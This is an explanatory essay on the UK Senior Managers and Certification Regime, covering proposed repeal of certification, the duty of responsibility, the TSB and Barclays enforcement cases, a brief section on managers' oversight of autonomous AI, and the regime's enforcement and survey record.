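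The change affects 37,000 non-bank businesses, according to Law360's *FCA Non-Financial Misconduct Regime Will Endanger Careers*. It reported lawyers' warnings that the rules could unfairly damage careers, because firms may be too cautious in hiring and in writing references. I think this worry is strongest for cases near the threshold for a breach. A firm may find it safer to record a workplace argument as a breach than to explain later why it did not, and a recruiter choosing between two good candidates may pick the one without a breach on their reference.

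### The proposal to end formal certification

The Financial Services and Markets Bill now includes the Treasury's July 2025 proposal, described by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), to repeal sections 63E and 63F. The regulators would use the repeal to drop formal certification.

EconoTimes reported that the roughly 139,000 people affected perform about 261,000 certified functions. The FCA estimates that its whole package, which includes fewer approvals of senior managers, would save firms £229.9 million a year. That is about 53% of what they spend on complying with the regime, which implies a current total of about £434 million a year. Firms would pay £61.7 million in one-off costs, which they would recover in a little over three months if the estimate is right.

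The FCA also estimates a net benefit of £1.91 billion over ten years. This is roughly what you get by discounting ten years of savings at 3.5%, the Treasury's standard rate, and subtracting the one-off costs. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the annual saving, which depends on how much firms spend now. The FCA said in April that it was gathering evidence on those baseline costs, and DAC Beachcroft reported that the regulator had launched an online survey of firms. Firms' estimates could be too high, since they want a lighter regime and may find it hard to separate the cost of certification from that of checks they would make anyway.

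Firms would still have to check that relevant staff are competent and suitable and meet the conduct standards, but they would no longer have a fixed annual deadline or have to issue a formal certificate. This may change little besides the paperwork at a careful firm. However, a careless firm could go years without checking whether an adviser is still competent, and a supervisor could no longer use a missing certificate as evidence of the lapse.

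Firms would also report fewer conduct rule breaches. For most staff below senior manager level, they would report only cases that end in a final written warning or dismissal, and would have up to 14 months to do so. The longest wait would barely change, because a firm that disciplines someone in early September can already wait almost 14 months before its annual report is due. The higher threshold matters more, because firms would no longer report first written warnings and the FCA could miss a run of them in one sales team. Senior managers and some other employees would remain under separate reporting requirements.

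The FCA has admitted that regulators would have less information and fewer preventive tools, and this applies to certified staff as well as to senior appointments. For staff who now need certificates, much of the remaining protection would depend on references. The final rules will have to define which hires still require a reference once the "certification function" category no longer exists.

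## When a senior manager can be penalised, and whether the regime works

Under section 66 of FSMA, a regulator can fine or publicly censure a senior manager for misconduct, and can suspend or restrict their approval. It can also ban them from the industry under section 56 if it decides they are not fit and proper. Misconduct takes several legal forms, including breach of the duty of responsibility, which applies only to senior managers.

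### What the regulator has to prove

The duty appears in section 66A for the FCA and in almost the same words in section 66B for the PRA. Under section 66A, in *Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*, of FSMA, the FCA has to show four things:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time.
2. The firm was breaking a regulatory requirement at that time.
3. The manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
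4. The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach happening or continuing.

The FCA has to prove these points on the balance of probabilities, as in a civil case. A breach by the firm, however serious, is therefore not enough by itself to penalise a senior manager.

The first element applies only to people with the regulator's approval, because the Act defines a senior manager that way. A deputy filling in under the 12-week rule has no approval and so is not subject to the duty, although the conduct rules for senior managers now apply to them. The Financial Services and Markets Bill will have to widen the definition if the duty is to cover managers whom firms only notify to the regulator.

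The statement of responsibilities and the responsibilities map are the obvious evidence for the third element. Under its guidance, the FCA also considers how the firm worked in practice, including who chaired meetings and who gave instructions, so a narrowly drafted statement won't protect someone who actually ran the area.

Most arguments will be about the fourth element. The FCA asks what a competent manager in that job would have done at the time, given what they knew or ought to have known. Its guidance rules out judging with hindsight. The FCA considers whether the manager understood the business, followed up warnings, chose suitable people to delegate to and kept checking on them. It also considers the firm's size and complexity.

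The words "or continuing" mean that managers who inherit a problem can also be penalised. Enhanced and dual-regulated firms must therefore take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information they need, usually in a handover note from their predecessor. The FCA wants the note to include opinions on what needs attention first, as well as facts and figures. The note can later be used as evidence of what the new manager knew and what nobody told them, so it may count against them or protect them.

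Suppose the customer app at Harbour Vale, the invented investment platform, fails for three days in 2027, and the FCA finds that the firm broke its rules on overseeing suppliers. The operations officer is an approved senior manager whose statement covers the app, so the first three elements are easy to prove. If the officer started two months before the failure and was warned in the handover note that the supplier had never tested its backup, the case depends on how they responded. An officer who demanded a test, set a date and told the board would have a good defence even if the app failed before that date, but one who only filed the note would not.

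### Why the burden of proof moved

Under the 2013 Act as originally passed, once the regulator had proved the first three elements, the manager was guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. Section 25 of the *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* removed that defence and made the absence of reasonable steps a fourth element that the regulator must prove. The change took effect on 10 May 2016, two months after the regime began for banks, and no regulator brought a case under the original version.

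The argument for the original design was that managers know what they did and why, whereas an investigator has to reconstruct it years later from committee minutes. After HBOS, it seemed reasonable to ask a highly paid executive to explain what they had done to prevent a disaster in their own division. The rule would also have given managers a strong reason to supervise actively and keep records.

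Critics thought it unfair that someone could lose their career because they could not prove they had behaved properly. A large fine resembles a criminal punishment, so the rule could also have been challenged under the right to a fair trial, which includes the presumption of innocence. Good candidates might have refused senior jobs, and those who accepted might have spent their time documenting decisions instead of making them. By 2016 the government also planned to extend the regime to tens of thousands of smaller firms, for which a rule designed for failed banks looked excessive.

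The practical difference is probably smaller than the dispute suggested. Regulators can demand documents and compel people to answer questions, and a manager with no record of having done anything will struggle under either rule. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin or evenly balanced, as it may be when a committee took the decision and kept poor minutes. This was one of the problems the Parliamentary Commission wanted to solve. Statements and maps make it much easier to show who was responsible, but they contain no evidence of what that person did.

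### Other grounds for action

The duty is one of four main ways in which the law can punish a senior manager for what happened at a firm.

| Ground | What the authorities must show | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a conduct rule | The person broke the rule, whether or not the firm also broke one | Most staff and all directors |
| Knowing involvement | The firm broke a requirement and the person was knowingly concerned in it | Approved persons, employees and directors |
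| Duty of responsibility | The four elements above | Approved senior managers |
| Causing a bank to fail (section 36 of the 2013 Act) | The person's decision caused the failure, they knew of the risk, and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected | Senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms |

Section 36 is the only criminal offence among them, so prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. They do not appear to have used it so far. Unlike section 36, the duty can apply to an ordinary breach at a healthy firm, and it does not require proof that the manager knew about the risk.

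The duty is much harder to distinguish from the second conduct rule for senior managers, which also requires reasonable steps to ensure compliance. Under the 2013 version of the duty, managers had to prove that they had taken such steps, which gave regulators an advantage they did not have under the conduct rule. Since 2016 the regulator has had to prove a lack of reasonable steps under both, and the duty also requires it to prove a breach by the firm. A regulator with enough evidence to prove a breach of the duty will therefore usually have enough to prove a breach of the conduct rule as well.

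### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

Carlos Abarca's case shows this overlap. Abarca was chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, and held SMF18. TSB still ran on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, wanted to move it to a platform that Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, SABIS, would build and operate.

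TSB moved its customer data to a new IT platform on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca concentrates on how he satisfied himself that SABIS was ready. Every service that went live early had run into problems, yet he did not ensure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope with the rest. About two weeks before the move, SABIS sent TSB a letter expressing confidence in the platform. The letter relied on assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which were closer to statements of good intention than reports of finished work, and some tests were still incomplete. Abarca told the board in one paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he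 was satisfied its letter could be relied on, but the board papers did not include the letter.

The PRA thought he should have reassessed SABIS after the early problems, found out which preparations were complete, and checked whether SABIS had challenged what its suppliers told it. Contracts that met the outsourcing rules were not enough without real oversight. The PRA did not accuse him of dishonesty or recklessness. It acknowledged that he had been instrumental in postponing the move from November 2017, and that he and TSB believed throughout that they would not go ahead until they were ready. It still concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job.

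Abarca's statement of responsibilities, which gave him the design and management of the migration, helped to establish that this was his job. TSB had split responsibility for the outsourcing rules between two senior managers, but it had clearly left the relationship with SABIS to him. The FSA lacked this kind of evidence when it investigated HBOS.

The PRA based the fine on 15% of the £777,356.86 he earned in the tax year before the breach ended, or about £116,600. It made no adjustment for his cooperation or for deterrence. He received a 30% discount for settling early, so he paid £81,620, a little over a tenth of that year's income. The PRA had already fined TSB £18.9 million. With the FCA's share, the bank's penalties came to about £48.5 million, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*.

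The PRA found that Abarca had breached the second conduct rule for senior managers. Linklaters, a law firm, describes the case as the first UK action for breach of any of the senior manager rules. The facts also seem to fit the duty of responsibility, since Abarca was an approved manager, TSB had broken PRA rules in his area and he had not taken reasonable steps. But the PRA did not need the duty, because it could point to things he himself had failed to do. Macfarlanes, another law firm, noted these direct findings in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* and wondered whether a regulator would ever hold a manager liable for failings by the people beneath them. Such a case would be a harder test of the regime.

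### Jes Staley and Barclays

Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays, has been penalised twice under the regime. In 2018 the FCA and PRA fined him a total of £642,430 for his response to a whistleblower's letter, whose author he had tried to identify. They found that he had breached the individual conduct rule that requires due skill, care and diligence.

The second case concerned his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved a letter in which Barclays told the FCA that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their contact had ended well before he joined the bank in December 2015. Emails later showed that Staley had described Epstein as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and that they were in touch in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015.

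The FCA decided in October 2023 to ban Staley from senior roles and fine him £1.8 million. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which ruled against him on 26 June 2025. It found that he knew the letter was inaccurate when he approved it and that he recklessly misled the FCA, according to Fountain Court's *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025), a summary by the chambers of the FCA's lead barrister. The FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) explains that the tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million because Barclays had since decided to withhold deferred shares that he might have received. The FCA issued its final notice on 23 July 2025.

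The rules at issue in the Upper Tribunal's *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) were the individual rules on integrity and on openness with regulators, and the senior manager rule on disclosure. None of them depends on who was responsible for what at Barclays. The Approved Persons Regime already required integrity and openness, so the FSA could have brought much the same case under it. The outcome confirms that the FCA will pursue the head of a major bank for misleading it, but is little evidence of how well statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps work.

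Neither man's penalty rested on the duty of responsibility, and there is no sign that any other published penalty has.

### Reasonable steps when an AI system acts

Abarca relied too readily on a supplier's word, and managers who deploy autonomous AI systems could make the same mistake. *The Mills Review*, which the FCA published in July 2026, sorts the use of AI in retail finance into five levels of autonomy. It concludes that the senior managers regime works well at the first three, where people still make the decisions. Oversight becomes harder at the fourth, where the AI prepares a decision and a person authorises it. At the fifth, the AI acts within set limits while a person monitors it, and the manager may find it hard to show meaningful control. The review expects better testing tools to help, and reports that firms want clearer guidance on reasonable steps. A manager cannot check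 each of several thousand automated lending decisions a day, so sensible guidance would focus on the limits they set, the tests they ordered and how quickly they could stop the system.

Following its January report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee had already asked for guidance on how the regime applies to AI, as Simmons & Simmons note. In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), but a partner at the law firm BCLP complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they did little to clarify what the regulator expects. On 24 November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The reminder makes clear who is answerable,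 but managers still have to guess how much checking would be enough.

### The enforcement record

Penalties under the regime are rare. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025), the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules by 8 July 2025, of which 22 were still running. The investigations had led to eight fines, six of them accompanied by bans. This total excludes penalties that were still open to appeal, which at that date would have included Staley's second fine. About one in ten of the 76 investigations that had ended had therefore led to a final fine.

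The count covers junior staff as well as senior managers, and it leaves out cases that the PRA brought alone, such as Abarca's. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people, according to a freedom of information response that Macfarlanes cites. The firm expected more fines within two years, but few followed.

Several respondents to the regulators' 2023 review said there had been too few penalties and the threat of them was losing its force. They also complained that investigations took too long and harmed people's careers and wellbeing. The FCA replied that the regime is a standard part of how supervisors deal with firms, so it should not be seen as primarily an enforcement tool. It said it had cut its caseload to speed up investigations and expected more penalties. It also pointed to 26 sanctions since 2022 for older misconduct under the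 Approved Persons Regime.

Those 26 sanctions partly explain the low numbers. Most firms joined the regime only in December 2019, and the FCA was still working through conduct from before then. Cases also take years, and Abarca was fined five years after the failed migration.

A more optimistic explanation for the low number of penalties is that managers behave better because they fear being penalised. The low number cannot establish this, because weak enforcement would produce it too. The 98 investigations also make this explanation harder to accept in full, since the FCA evidently found plenty of conduct worth investigating. Some of those cases will have ended because the person had done nothing wrong, and an investigation can frighten other managers even if it ends without a fine. But investigations are a poor deterrent if they fall equally on people who took reasonable steps and people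 who did not.

The regime was originally meant to hold senior people responsible for failures in the areas they ran, and its record looks weakest against that purpose. Abarca's case clearly fits it. Staley's cases concern his own dealings with a whistleblower and a regulator, so more cases like these would not show that the new allocation of responsibilities was working.

### Whether behaviour has changed

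Firms and other respondents were much more positive about the regime's effect on behaviour than about enforcement. The 2023 review drew 140 responses, which the FCA summarised as follows.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The regime has made it easier to hold individuals to account | 89% | 2% |
| The fitness requirements help firms appoint suitable senior managers | 78% | 5% |
| The regime has improved firms' soundness and conduct | 71% | 8% |
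| The regime has made it easier for firms to discipline staff | 57% | 12% |

Many respondents also reported better governance and culture. Some said non-executive directors felt more able to challenge executives because everyone's responsibilities were clearer. A minority said the regime had led senior managers to protect themselves and their own areas instead of working together.

These figures are useful evidence of how people who deal with the regime see it. The low share who disagreed is striking, given how much firms complain about the paperwork. But the respondents chose to take part, and firms have little reason to tell their regulator that their managers behave no better than before. The FCA also calculated the percentages by combining survey answers with its own reading of responses that did not use the survey.

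Even candid respondents could not separate the regime's effect from that of other changes after the financial crisis. Banks had to hold more capital, defer more of their bonuses and pay very large fines for past misconduct, which could also have made managers more careful. Respondents can describe clearer reporting lines from experience, but not how many bad loans or mis-sold products their firm would have had without the regime.

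The regime's staggered start allows a better test than a survey of opinions, which cannot measure what firms did. Banks came under the regime more than three years before most solo-regulated firms, so a researcher could compare how upheld complaints, rule breaches or risky lending changed in the two groups during that time. The comparison would need care, because banks differ from financial advisers in many other ways and were more closely supervised throughout.
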